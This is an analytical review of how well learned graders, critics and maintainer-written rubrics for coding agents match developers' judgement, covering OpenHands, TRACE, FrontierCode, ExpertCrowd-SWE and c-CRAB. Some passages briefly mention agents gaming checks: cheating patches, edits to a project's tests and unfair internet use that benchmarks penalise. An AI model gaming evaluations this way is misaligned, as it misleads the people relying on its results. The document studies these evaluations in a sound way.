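OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, has a grader trained on the outcomes of real work. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) divided 38,241 conversations with users into 151,837 segments. Each segment starts with a user's request and ends when the agent reports that it has finished.

They tried two outcomes as training targets. The first was whether the project merged the resulting pull request, so every segment behind a pull request got the same label. The second was code survival, the share of a segment's added or modified lines that remain in the final merged diff. Survival is measured at the merge, so it doesn't show whether the code lasted after that. Only 6% of segments had a merge label and 4% had a survival label.

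To make use of the rest, Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 model mark every segment for 24 features, such as a misunderstood request, skipped testing or a user asking to undo the work. They then trained a small model, based on Qwen3 4B, to predict both the features and the outcome. This critic reads the transcript of the agent's work, including commands and their output, so it grades how the agent worked as well as the code.

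The best version counted a segment as successful only if every line survived, and predicted this with an AUC of 0.69. Without the 24 features, the AUC was 0.65. When Wang and colleagues counted 50% survival as success, the AUC fell to 0.54, close to chance. The result depends so heavily on the cut-off that it may not generalize to other data.

Wang and colleagues offer thin evidence for their conclusion that survival is a better training target than merging. They base it on critics trained on both outcomes and features, which scored 0.69 for survival and 0.58 for merging. Critics trained on outcomes alone scored nearly the same for both, at 0.65 and 0.64. Each score also measures a critic against the target it was trained on.

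There is better evidence that test results are a poor substitute for survival or merging. Critics trained only on benchmark tests had an AUC of 0.45 for survival and 0.48 for merging. On SWE-bench, attempts that o3 marked as incomplete passed the tests 21 percentage points less often than others, but in real use the same mark made no measurable difference to success. This may be because a real user can ask the agent to finish the job in the next message.

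The critic's ability to predict test results is less certain. Wang and colleagues used it to choose among eight attempts at each of 148 benchmark tasks that had both passing and failing attempts. Its choices passed 73.8% of the time, compared with 57.9% for random choices. But when Zeng and colleagues tested the OpenHands critic on other sets of attempts, its AUC was 0.49 and 0.52, about what chance would give. This may be partly because critics can rely on patterns specific to one coding model. The version trained on survival alone improved selection among Claude Sonnet 4.5's attempts but did worse than random selection among Claude Opus 4.5's.

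According to OpenHands' *The Verification Stack* (2026), the critic scores a run while the agent is still working, and a low score can stop the run or trigger another attempt before a person sees the result. This creates a new selection effect, because a stopped run never gets a merge or survival label. Unless OpenHands lets some low-scoring runs continue, its future training data won't show which ones users would have kept.

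## How closely do learned graders match developers' judgement?

Published agreement between learned graders and people ranges from little better than guessing to more than 90%. Most of the low figures come from studies of which of two plausible pieces of code a developer would prefer, while most of the high ones come from checking code against an explicit rule or a known answer. One of the high figures comes from a study in which the right answer was the same every time.

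### Predicting which suggestion a developer chose

*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* offers the most direct test, because it compares learned graders' judgements with choices that people made while using coding tools. Its method, TRACE, covers three settings, with about 500 choices from each. In code completion, an editor extension offered two ways to fill in the code at the cursor, and the developer picked one to insert. In editing, the developer highlighted some code, described a change and picked one of two results. In chat, a user of the public comparison site Chatbot Arena asked for code and picked the better of two replies.

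The researchers gave the same options to 13 graders: seven general-purpose language models, four language models trained as judges, and two reward models. They showed the language models every pair in both orders. One of their two accuracy measures excluded the pairs on which a model's choice changed with the order. By that measure, the best accuracy was 68.1% for completion, 56.1% for editing and 67.4% for chat, compared with 50% for guessing.

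The editing result, from a trained judge called Skywork Critic, is barely distinguishable from chance. Skywork Critic gave the same answer regardless of the order of the options on only about 285 pairs, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 50% to 62%. Luck also usually inflates the top score among 13 graders slightly. Skywork Critic scores 93% on RewardBench, a general benchmark for judges, so a high score there is weak evidence of how well a model predicts developers' choices.

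Human annotators didn't predict these choices perfectly either. They judged 30 pairs from each setting, and the majority's choice matched the original user's on 83% of completions (95% interval about 66% to 93%), 67% of edits (49% to 81%) and 70% of chats (52% to 83%). The intervals are wide because the samples are small, and each includes the best grader's accuracy, though barely for completions. The study therefore shows that graders predict developers' choices poorly, but it gives much weaker evidence that other developers would do better.

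### When swapping the options changes the answer

Excluding changed answers from the accuracy score makes an inconsistent grader look better than it is. Atla Selene 1, another trained judge, had the best chat accuracy at 67.4%, but the published figures imply that it gave a usable, consistent answer on only 36% of the pairs. An evaluator relying on it would have no verdict for the rest.

The study's other measure, overall accuracy, counts an answer as wrong if it changes when the pair's order is swapped. This puts language models at a disadvantage to reward models, whose scores don't depend on order. A language model that guessed at random each time would be right in both orders on only 25% of pairs, while a reward model that guessed would be right on 50%.

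A compromise is to give half credit for a changed answer, since the judge was right in one of the two orders. If c is the share of pairs with a consistent answer and a is the accuracy on those pairs, then

accuracy with half credit = c × a + (1 − c) / 2.

For Claude Sonnet 4 on completions, c is about 0.816 and a is 0.681, which gives an expected accuracy of 0.556 + 0.092 = 0.648 if an evaluator shows each pair once in a random order. The table gives the top grader under each treatment, assuming all the inconsistent cases were changed answers and not unusable output.

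| Setting | Changed answers discarded | Half credit | Counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | Claude Sonnet 4, 68.1% | Claude Sonnet 4, 64.8% | GRM-Gemma-2B, 60.8% |
| Editing | Skywork Critic, 56.1% | Skywork Critic, 53.5% | PairRM, 47.0% |
| Chat | Atla Selene 1, 67.4% | GPT-5 mini, 63.7% | GPT-5 mini, 57.6% |

The two reward models are GRM-Gemma-2B and PairRM. Under the strictest treatment, the small GRM-Gemma-2B beats every language model on completions, the best of which scores 55.6%, but its lead probably isn't real. Its accuracy was 54.6% on prompts short enough for it to read in full, compared with 100% on prompts that the researchers had to cut off.

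The perfect score may be a result of how the researchers chose the completion examples. They kept only cases in which the developer had picked the second suggestion, to exclude people who accept the first one without reading further. Any bias towards the second option, such as a tie-breaking rule, therefore raises a reward model's measured accuracy. On edits, PairRM had the highest score, but it was below what random guessing would achieve.

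Shi, Ma and colleagues, in *Judging the Judges*, studied how the order of the options affects a judge's choice, using more than 150,000 evaluations by 15 language models. They found that order effects in capable judges are not random, and that the same judge can favor the first option on one task and the second on another. An evaluator therefore can't measure the bias on one task and apply the same correction to all the others. Judging each pair in both orders corrects for the bias whichever position the judge favors.

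A model that strongly favours one answer position can appear to have consistent opinions about code. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to choose between two descriptions, such as "minimal commenting" and "extensive commenting", and then between two programs that matched them. Qwen3-8B's two choices agreed 90% of the time, but its answer letter never changed when the researchers swapped the options, so its apparent consistency came from picking the same position.

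### What the judges over- and underweight

TRACE also estimates which qualities influence developers and judges. The researchers had GPT-4o list the differences between pairs of responses, and had three engineers explain their choices on 30 pairs per setting. A language model merged these differences and explanations into ten criteria for each setting, such as "explicitness and clarity" or "robustness and error handling". GPT-5.1 then marked which response in each pair was better on each criterion, or whether they tied.

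These marks became the inputs to a logistic regression, which learns a weight for each criterion:

P(first response chosen) = sigmoid(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₁₀s₁₀).

Here s is 1 if the first response does better on a criterion, −1 if the second does, and 0 for a tie. The researchers fitted one set of weights to the developers' choices and a separate set to each grader's choices, then compared them.

When judging completions, GPT-5 gave explicitness a weight 0.50 lower than developers did. This multiplies the effect on the odds by e^(−0.5), or about 0.61, so if greater explicitness doubles the odds of a developer choosing a completion, it raises the odds of GPT-5 choosing it by about 20%. GPT-5 gave more weight than developers to whether the code's logic matched the expected behavior.

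In one example, developers and graders compared two completions of a function that counts, for each day's stock price, how many days in a row just before it had prices no higher. The first completion handled every day in the same loop. The second set the first day's answer explicitly and started the loop on the second day. The developer chose the second, but five of the eight graders that gave a consistent answer chose the first, which was shorter.

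In chat, GPT-5, GPT-4o, o3-mini and Skywork Critic all gave more weight to code explanations than users did. Several graders undervalued solutions tailored to the user's problem. On edits, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.1 70B gave explicitness too little weight, while Skywork Critic gave it too much.

Some of these differences are probably noise. The study compares 13 graders with developers on 30 criteria and flags 35 of the 390 comparisons as statistically significant. About 20 would pass a 5% test by chance even if every grader weighted every criterion as developers do. A pooled analysis across graders, which finds a significant difference on eight of the 30 criteria, is more convincing. But each comparison uses the same estimate of the developers' weights, which comes from only about 500 choices. If that sample happened to overstate how much developers value explicitness, nearly every grader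 would seem to undervalue it.

### Ratings of readability

With a readability rating, a grader doesn't have to choose between two options, but it may be unclear what the numbers mean. *Human-Aligned Code Readability Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ouédraogo, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten models' ratings with people's ratings of 656 snippets from older readability datasets. Its benchmark, CoReEval, includes code in Java, Python and CUDA, a language for programming graphics processors.

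The models rated 65% of the snippets readable, compared with 44% for people. The gap was widest for CUDA, at 49% against 16%. The models also ranked the snippets differently from people, with correlations between their ratings of 0.25 for Java, 0.02 for Python and 0.00 for CUDA. This is a larger problem than uniform leniency, which an evaluator could correct by lowering all the scores or raising the passing mark.

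An older statistical model, built from measurable features of the code, reached a correlation of 0.31 on Java. The language models also did worse than individual human raters, who reached about 0.5 in two of the same datasets. However, the language models' correlations appear to combine all ten models, which are now old. Six have 7 billion parameters or fewer, and the larger ones, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, mostly gave lower scores that were closer to people's.

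Ouédraogo and colleagues also told the models which six qualities developers consider important, such as shallow nesting and a clear purpose. This reduced the average error on Java test code by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale, but increased it by about the same amount on ordinary Java code. The models' explanations changed much more. For ordinary Java code, the share that mentioned nesting rose from 12% to 85%. An evaluator who read only the explanations might conclude that the models had learned to judge code as developers do, although their scores had hardly moved.

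Mokhova and colleagues found a similar mismatch with newer models. They hired 73 programmers to rate 2,944 pairs of Python solutions that differed in commenting, modularity, complexity or readability. Three programmers rated each pair on a six-point scale from a strong preference for one solution to a strong preference for the other. The five models with the most consistent preferences then rated the same pairs. Most of these models chose the extremes far more often than the programmers did. GPT-5 mini used the scale much as the programmers did overall, but its ratings of individual pairs were often quite different from theirs, so comparing only the averages would have made it look like a good substitute for human raters.

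### Judging correctness by reading the code

Correctness depends less on taste, and tests can be used to check it. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* compared eight models' judgements of whether 2,686 Java and Python functions met their descriptions with the results of the functions' tests. The best judge, GPT-4-turbo, had a kappa of 0.21 with the test results for Java and 0.10 for Python.

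The grader accepted 72% of the correct Java functions but also 50% of the incorrect ones. For Python, it accepted 46% of the correct functions and 35% of the incorrect ones. At these rates, if one coding system's share of correct functions were ten percentage points higher than another's, their acceptance rates would differ by only 10 × (0.72 − 0.50) = 2.2 points for Java and 1.1 points for Python.

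Models have improved considerably at this task since GPT-4-turbo. On CodeJudgeBench, Jiang and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B, a small model that reasons before answering, beat trained judges with up to 70 billion parameters, which suggests that such reasoning helps a great deal. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored almost perfectly on JudgeBench, an earlier benchmark, but was substantially less accurate on CodeJudgeBench, where strong models had written the incorrect solutions and the errors were often subtle.

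CodeJudgeBench measures only whether a judge can tell correct answers to programming-contest problems from incorrect ones. A judge that scored perfectly on it could still choose the less maintainable version of the wholesaler's pagination code.

These judgements also depend on details that do not affect whether the code works. In the 2026 version of their study, Jiang and colleagues found that all 26 judges were sensitive to the order of the responses, the names of variables and misleading comments. In *Don’t Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025), longer variable names and comments asserting that the code was correct made judges more likely to accept it, while misleading descriptions of the task made them less likely to. The effect of longer names appeared at just two characters and grew with length. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by as much as 26.7 percentage points.

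Whether such a cue is a bias depends on what the judge is evaluating. A descriptive variable name makes code more readable, but it isn't evidence that a calculation is right. If the judge gives a single verdict on "quality", good names can offset a bug. Separate verdicts on correctness and readability at least make it possible to notice when this happens.

In *The effort halo*, Faros AI reports that extra comments, persuasive language, logging and error handling did not raise the judges' scores in tests of its own evaluations, and in several experiments lowered them. The judges still consistently favoured some models' coding styles, which could decide a close comparison.

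### Explicit rules and known answers

Graders do much better when someone has already decided what counts as a fault. In *ProjDevBench*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents build whole programs from written specifications. Scripts checked simple rules, such as which standard libraries the code could use. A language model checked rules harder to express as a search, such as a ban on keeping a bookstore system's main data permanently in memory.

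The model's verdicts on rule violations matched the majority of human reviewers 85.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.710. Those figures imply chance agreement of about 49%, so the model didn't reach 85.2% by giving nearly every program the same verdict. Lu and colleagues don't report how many verdicts they compared, so the precision of the result can't be judged. They also report a strong correlation between the model's readability scores and people's, in contrast to CoReEval. The difference may be because their reviewers and the model worked from the same criteria, and because whole programs by different agents may differ more in readability than short snippets do.

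The advantage of explicit rules also shows up within a single study. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) tested three models as judges of whether coding agents stay within their instructions, using 200 examples labeled by three people. The judges agreed closely with people on specific checks, such as which files an agent had read. They did worse at judging whether the agent had followed its instructions overall, because that meant tracing many actions through a long log and working out their combined effect.

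Learned graders can agree almost completely with human reviewers when they have a known answer to compare against. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) used a grader to decide whether a reported security flaw matched the documented evidence of a real one. The grader agreed with two security researchers on 48 of 50 findings, and the researchers agreed with each other on all 50. A further check of every match the grader accepted across the full evaluation found only one mistake. This grader had to recognize a flaw that someone had already found and described, which is much easier than deciding whether unfamiliar code has one.

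### Why agreement varies so much

High agreement can reflect the choice of examples as well as the judge's ability. *High Agreement, Shallow Reasoning* (Amorim, Fortunato and colleagues, 2026) asked two models to compare 146 pieces of Java code before and after a refactoring, a change meant to improve code's structure without altering what it does. GPT-5 mini preferred the refactored version 91.8% of the time and Llama 4 Scout 82.9%. The study counts these choices as agreement with human reviewers.

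But the refactored version was always the right answer and always the second option, so a program that printed "code 2" every time would have scored 100%. The sample also contained only cases in which two reviewers had agreed that the refactoring was correct. This excluded disputed cases, and agreeing that a refactoring is correct isn't quite the same as preferring the result. The study would be much more informative if it varied the order and included refactorings that reviewers had rejected.

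Amorim and colleagues report a kappa of 0.73 between the two models, but their published counts give about 0.09. The models gave the same answer on 115 of the 146 pairs (78.8%). Both chose the refactored version so often that chance alone would produce about 76.6% agreement. Kappa is therefore (0.788 − 0.766) / (1 − 0.766) ≈ 0.09.

Measured agreement also depends on how close two scores must be to count as agreeing. *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM* (2026) compared GPT-3.5's scores with a human annotator's on 200 problems. For the same scores, kappa was 0.64 when a difference of up to three points counted as agreement and 0.38 when the limit was one point.

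Close pairs are harder to judge than obvious ones, as the subtle errors in CodeJudgeBench show. *Judging the Judges* reports that the difference in quality between two answers also strongly affects whether a judge gives the same verdict when their order is swapped. Google's judge did much better on patches that the human raters agreed about. TRACE's pairs are probably close too, because two capable models produced the suggestions and the typical pair of completions differed by only five lines. An evaluator comparing two good coding agents will mainly have close pairs, so an average over easy and hard pairs can hide how well a grader does on the cases that matter most.

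Missing context explains some of the remaining disagreement. Amorim and colleagues examined the 33 pairs on which at least one model failed to choose the refactored version. They attributed 13 to the models judging a piece of code without considering the rest of the program. In another 10, the models misread what a change did. GPT-5 mini, for example, rejected a refactoring because it might "lose functionality", although the new method only gathered repeated checks in one place. Disagreements occurred in 29% of pairs where the change moved code into a new method and 15% of pairs where it renamed a variable.

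More context doesn't always help, however. The study of GPT-4-turbo repeated its analysis on functions that used only the language's standard library, and the judges did no better, apparently because they couldn't interpret the code they were given.

Better models should help with some of these causes more than others. A stronger model should follow code more accurately, and one that can search the repository will have more information about the project. Neither ability reveals how many comments a particular developer likes. In TRACE, GPT-5 was no better than the smaller GPT-5 mini at predicting chat users' choices, as one would expect if reasoning ability were not the main limit. The newest judges that these studies compared with humans, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, are about a year old. No study yet seems to have tested the strongest models of late 2026 against developers'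 own choices.

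## Can a maintainer's standards be written down for a machine to apply?

A general-purpose grader doesn't account for a project's own conventions, so some benchmark builders have asked maintainers to write them down for each task. The most elaborate attempt is FrontierCode, a June 2026 benchmark of mergeable code. The participating maintainers turned many of their standards, including some about design, into automated checks. It is much less clear whether the results match the decisions these maintainers would make on real pull requests.

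FrontierCode comes from Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin and, according to its *Research* page, trains its own models for software engineering. Cognition is therefore grading both its competitors and itself. The newsletter Latent Space (2026) traces the project partly to METR's finding that many patches that pass tests would not be merged.

### What the maintainers write

More than 20 open-source developers wrote the 150 tasks in the first version of FrontierCode (Lu, Pan and colleagues, *Introducing FrontierCode*, 2026). The tasks cover 36 repositories, and each took its maintainer over 40 hours. The full set therefore took more than 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work for one person.

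The tasks come from chains of related pull requests or from freeform requests. An agent gets a description about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, plus the project's guidelines on testing, formatting and style. It has to infer the rest from the code, as a human contributor would.

The maintainer then writes criteria covering six questions: whether the patch solves the problem, whether it breaks anything else, whether it passes the project's build and style checks, whether the agent's own tests capture the intended behavior, whether the patch stays within scope, and whether the code is well designed and readable. Programs check most of these, and an LLM judge assesses the more subjective ones.

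| What the check covers | How it works | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior | Runs the maintainer's tests on the patched code | Test results |
| Behavior, where good solutions can differ widely | A language model adapts the tests to the patch, then the tests run | Test results, after the model's edits |
| Build, style and existing features | Runs a command | Whether the command succeeds |
| The agent's own tests | Runs them on the old code | Whether they fail, as they should |
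| Scope | Compares the changed files and lines with set limits | The limits, sometimes with an LLM judge |
| Code quality | An LLM judge reads the diff alongside a written instruction | Whether its score reaches a threshold |

The check on the agent's own tests catches tests that would pass even if the agent had done nothing. It works best for bug fixes. For a new feature, almost any test fails on the old code, because the code it calls doesn't exist yet. A test that called the wholesaler's `orders_on_page` function without checking the result would satisfy this requirement.

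The scope check can list files that the agent may change, must leave alone or must delete. It can also limit how many lines or files change and how much the code grows. An LLM judge reads the patch to check finer limits, such as keeping a change inside one function.

Adapted tests address the problem in OpenAI's pylint example, where a working solution failed because it gave a function a different name. Cognition's tool, mutagent, uses a language model to edit the tests or the submitted code so that the two fit together. These edits may hide a real fault. Suppose an agent numbers the wholesaler's pages from 0, while the site's existing links start at 1. If the model treats this as a superficial difference and shifts the numbers in the tests, the patch will pass even though it sends every clerk to the wrong page. Lu and colleagues don't report how often such mistakes happen.

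### Blockers and weights

Each criterion has a weight, and the maintainer marks some as blockers, which a patch must meet to be mergeable. If a patch fails any blocker, its score is zero. Otherwise, its score is the total weight of the criteria it meets.

Suppose the wholesaler's contractor writes six criteria for the pagination task. One agent submits a neat patch but also tidies up the login page, which nobody asked it to touch. Another submits clumsy code that stays within the task.

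| Criterion | Blocker? | Weight | Neat patch | Clumsy patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page 2 of 45 orders shows orders 21 to 40 | Yes | 0.35 | Pass | Pass |
| Existing tests still pass | Yes | 0.20 | Pass | Pass |
| New tests fail on the old code | Yes | 0.15 | Pass | Pass |
| Only the orders page changes | Yes | 0.10 | Fail | Pass |
| The page size is set in one place | No | 0.10 | Pass | Fail |
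| Names follow the project's conventions | No | 0.10 | Pass | Fail |
| **Weight of criteria met** | | | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| **Score** | | | **0** | **0.80** |

Cognition reports both the pass rate (the share of runs that clear every blocker) and the average score. If an agent clears the blockers in two runs out of five, and those runs score 0.80 and 1.00, its pass rate is 40% and its average score is 36%. Each model gets five runs at every available level of reasoning effort, and Cognition publishes the result for the best level. This slightly favors models with more levels, since luck partly determines which level does best.

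Giving the neat patch zero puts it level with an empty submission, although a real maintainer could ask the author to undo the login changes. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 100 tasks by engineers from Toptal, a company that supplies freelance specialists, uses a milder rule. A failed blocker only caps the score, for example at 0.60. With that cap, the neat patch would score 0.60 and still rank below the clumsy one. Failing one of a separate group of conditions, called gates, does reduce the score to zero. One gate requires the agent to leave the project's own tests alone.

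Partial credit is useful because it separates weaker models. Four of the seven models in ExpertCrowd-SWE earned full credit on only 1.0% to 3.8% of their runs, so pass/fail grading would have given them nearly the same score. With partial credit, their scores ranged from 32.2% to 40.0%. The stricter rules affected relatively few of the 3,495 runs. Blockers capped the scores of 7.8%, and gates reduced 2.3% to zero. Removing both rules would have added 3.7 points to the leading score, Claude Opus 5.5's 67.3%, and left the ranking unchanged.

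A single rule can still decide the score for a whole task. Claude Opus 5.5 scored zero in every run of a task about canceling jobs in Asynq, a tool for running background work. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 75.6% on the same task, though its overall score was less than half that of Opus.

### Two patches that behave the same

Lu and colleagues published one FrontierCode task, from a C++ project called jsonschema. The agent must write a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, and use it for every warning the program prints. The function adds the prefix "warning:" and sends the message to standard error, the channel programs use for diagnostic messages. It must do so even when the user hasn't asked for detailed output.

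Some warnings run over several lines. Here are two ways to write one, with an invented message:

```cpp
// Meets the maintainer's criterion
LOG_WARNING() << "This option removes identifiers.\n"
              << "Use it only with older tools.\n";

// Fails it
LOG_WARNING() << "This option removes identifiers.\n";
std::cerr << "Use it only with older tools.\n";
```

Because `std::cerr` is standard error, both versions print the same text in the same place, and no test of the program's output could tell them apart. But the second version assumes that `LOG_WARNING()` will always write to standard error. If someone later changes the function to write to a log file, the first line of the warning will go to the file and the second line will still appear on the screen. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently wrote the second version and failed the task, because the criterion is a blocker.

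The maintainer's objection is sound, and it concerns the kind of maintainability fault that tests miss. Treating it as a blocker is more debatable, because the task is to use the new function wherever the code prints "warning:" followed by a message, and an agent could read that as covering only the first line.

Whether a benchmark counts design preferences can change which model looks best. Snorkel AI, which runs the Senior SWE-Bench benchmark, publishes a basic solve rate that leaves out design preferences and a "tasteful" solve rate that includes them. Ehrenberg (July 2026) reported in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* that GPT-5.5 led on the basic measure with 56.8%, compared with 39.8% for Claude Opus 4.8. On the tasteful measure, Opus 4.8 led GPT-5.5 by 25.0% to 15.9%. About 63% of Opus 4.8's basic solutions also met the design criteria, compared with 28% of GPT-5.5's.

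Part of that difference could come from a judge's bias toward one model's style. But METR's blind reviews found a similar weakness in GPT-5, an earlier OpenAI model, so the difference is probably at least partly real.

### Testing the rubric

FrontierCode checks each rubric for false positives and false negatives before using a task. An author first tries to get a passing score with a wrong or incomplete solution, as a lazy or dishonest programmer might. Devin also looks for ways to cheat. The author then writes a valid solution that differs from the reference, and the rubric is too rigid if that solution fails.

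Next, the author writes four solutions of different quality, whose scores should spread between 0% and 100%. If they should score about 10%, 40%, 70% and 100% but the first three all get zero, the rubric can't distinguish a nearly finished patch from a very poor one, and the author may need to turn some blockers into ordinary criteria. An experienced contributor and a Cognition researcher review every task. Researchers also solve a random selection themselves to check whether the instructions are clear and the grading is fair.

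Vrdoljak and colleagues build similar checks into their software, which automatically rejects a task unless the reference solution scores 1.0 and both the untouched project and a patch that only adds a comment score 0. Many tasks also include patches that the grader must classify correctly: 35 tasks have valid alternatives, 30 have cheating patches and 42 have lazy ones.

These procedures show that a rubric does what its author intended. They give less evidence about whether another maintainer of the same project would agree with the author, because the same person usually writes both the criteria and the solutions used to test them.

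Lu and colleagues' headline accuracy figure is an 81% reduction, but they are inconsistent about what was reduced. They twice describe it as a reduction in the false positive rate compared with SWE-Bench Pro. Elsewhere, they apply it to all misclassifications, which include false negatives, and to "other leading benchmarks" in general. The narrower description is better because it is limited to one kind of error and one benchmark, and the same percentage is unlikely to hold for both kinds of error across several benchmarks.

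An 81% reduction in the false positive rate doesn't by itself show how accurate the grader is. The rate could have fallen from 20% to 3.8%, or from 5% to about 1%. A grader can also lower its false positive rate just by rejecting more patches, so the reduction means little without the false negative rate. Lu and colleagues base the figure on an analysis of agents' runs but don't explain who decided which solutions were really wrong.

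Cognition doesn't seem to have published how often its LLM judge agrees with the maintainers. It could probably measure this already, because it has four solutions for each of 150 tasks, or 600 patches whose quality a maintainer decided in advance. A better test would have a second maintainer, who hadn't seen the rubric, decide whether to merge a sample of agents' patches. Vrdoljak and colleagues haven't measured agreement either, though they plan to audit their graders with an independent judge. Their benchmark depends less on LLM judges, which account for only 0.85% of its total weight, but a grader built almost entirely from tests of public behavior will miss most faults like the one in the `LOG_WARNING()` task.

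Cognition keeps its tasks private so that they don't end up in training data. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the blockers are reasonable, although Cognition offers to evaluate any developer's model. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page lists scores for the second version, but they come from Cognition's own data. Vrdoljak and colleagues compromised by publishing 24 of their 100 tasks with the graders.

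### Harder tasks and stricter rules

At launch, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score on FrontierCode's 50 hardest tasks, at 13.4%. It scored 34.3% on the hardest 100, which include those 50, and 51.8% on all 150. Version 1.1 kept the 100-task and 150-task sets and began giving zero to runs that used the internet unfairly, for example by consulting a source that contained the solution.

Version 2.0 followed in October 2026. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes tasks with 43% more blockers, from 55% more repositories, and reference solutions that change 67% more files and 89% more lines than those in version 1.1. The new tasks include security patches and performance work. They also put more weight on what Cognition calls thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that the agent should infer from the request and the code. For example, if the request describes a bug in one place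 and the same bug exists in related code, a thorough agent fixes both.

Every model that Cognition compared scored lower on the new version. The last column below estimates how far each score would have fallen from the extra blockers alone. If an agent clears each blocker independently with the same probability, a pass rate of p becomes p^1.43 with 43% more blockers. The estimate treats the published scores as pass rates, so it is only a rough guide.

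| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Estimate from extra blockers alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 42% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 41% |
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 50.0% | 23.9% | 37% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 35% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 34% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 31% |

The extra blockers could account for the whole fall in the top two models' scores, even if the work was no harder for those models. The other models' scores fell much further, so larger changes and less explicit requirements probably lowered them more. Blockers aren't independent, because an agent that misunderstands a task is likely to fail several at once. The true effect of adding blockers is therefore probably smaller than the estimate.

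Cognition's SWE-2 dropped from third place to sixth of eight, so the new version doesn't obviously favor its maker. The leading score has since risen. Journal du Net's *Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2* lists Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, at 49.1% and Gemini 4 Carbon at 41.1%. Small gaps near the top may be noise. On ExpertCrowd-SWE, Claude Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by 3.6 points, but the 95% interval ran from −1.4 to +9.7.

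### Mergeable, or better than that?

In 80% of version 2.0's tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, up from 60% in the first version. Cognition explains that its audits often found overlooked edge cases in the merged code. In one case, an automated audit found a security vulnerability, which Cognition reported to the project.

The merged change might still pass the rubric even though the reference differs from it, since some of the edits may be minor. But Cognition doesn't report how often merged changes would pass, and without that figure it is hard to interpret an agent's score as a measure of mergeability. Suppose an agent passes 45% of tasks. That is less than half the pass rate of merged human changes if they would pass 95% of the time, but three-quarters of it if they would pass 60%. A pass rate well below 100% for merged changes wouldn't be surprising,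 given METR's 68% for golden patches.

Maintainers merge work that some of FrontierCode's checks would probably reject. *Merged, Not Measured* tested 30 merged performance fixes by agents. Nine brought no significant speed-up on the main workload or made it slower, and nearly half changed the program's behavior on inputs that their tests never reached. Most of the fixes' tests also passed on the old code, which FrontierCode's check on agents' tests would count as a failure. But that check would be a poor fit for many performance fixes, because a test of the program's output should pass both before and after a pure speed-up.

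The rubrics are arguably closer to maintainers' real standards than their merge decisions are. No maintainer wants a security hole, and a busy reviewer who merges one has made a mistake. On this view, a FrontierCode pass means that a maintainer would accept the patch after studying the problem for 40 hours. That standard is useful for code that nobody will check carefully later, but it is stricter than the one in Cognition's announcement, which is whether the maintainer would actually merge the pull request. Low scores on FrontierCode therefore don't mean that maintainers would reject most agents' work.

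### Standards taken from documents and past reviews

Most teams can't spare forty hours of a maintainer's time per task, so researchers have looked for standards that maintainers have already expressed. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* takes them from projects' contribution guides. It splits each guide into single obligations and keeps a rule only if it is mandatory, governs the agent's own actions, and leaves evidence that a checker can inspect. The rules are easy to defend because the project wrote them, but this method excludes recommendations and any conventions that maintainers follow but never wrote down.

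Scale Labs has a strong language model explore the repository and write a weighted rubric once per task. A cheaper model can then apply the rubric almost as well as the strong one could. The rubric is the weak point, since people in *RubricBench* judged less accurately with model-written rubrics.

Another approach is to turn reviewers' past comments into tests. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Code Review Agent Benchmark* to build c-CRAB, which evaluates AI code reviewers. In one pull request to python-telegram-bot, a human reviewer pointed out that a function for checking keyboard layouts would crash on a list containing only the number 1. The corresponding test calls the function with that list and requires it to return False. To grade an AI reviewer, Zhang and colleagues have a coding agent revise the pull request using the reviewer's comments, then run the test. The AI reviewer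 gets credit if the revised code passes, however its comments were worded.

Only 234 of the 1,313 comments became tests that were kept. A language model first discarded more than half of the comments because they were conversational or couldn't be checked objectively. Another model turned 481 of the remaining 595 into tests that failed on the original code and passed on the corrected version. The last step kept only the tests that a coding agent could pass after reading the human comment. The discarded comments include thanks and questions, so the losses don't show that 82% of reviewers' standards are impossible to test. But the remaining comments are a selection of the most concrete ones.

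Only 42 of the 234 tests run the code and check what it does. The other 192 inspect the source code, often for a particular piece of text, which can make a test accept only one solution. In a pull request to PostHog, for example, a reviewer worried that a database field limited to 200 characters was too short and asked for `TextField`, a type meant for longer text. Claude Code raised the same worry but suggested a higher limit or a note in the documentation. Claude Code failed because the test looks for `TextField`, even though an LLM judge had treated the two comments as raising the same concern.

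The reviewer's suggestion was better, since a higher limit only postpones the problem. But the test would also reject any other good solution that didn't contain that word. When two of the researchers checked 50 tests against the original comments, they agreed with each other 84% of the time on whether a test captured the concern. The tests they disagreed on included some that covered only part of a comment or were too closely tied to one solution.

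The four AI reviewers each passed between 20.1% and 32.1% of the tests, and together they passed 41.5%. The human score of 100% isn't a fair comparison, because Zhang and colleagues kept a test only if the human comment had led to a fix. A reviewer that makes more comments also has more chances to pass a test. Claude Code, the top scorer, made 1,336 comments and passed about 75 tests, or one for every 18 comments. Codex made 324 comments and passed about 47 tests, or one for every seven comments.

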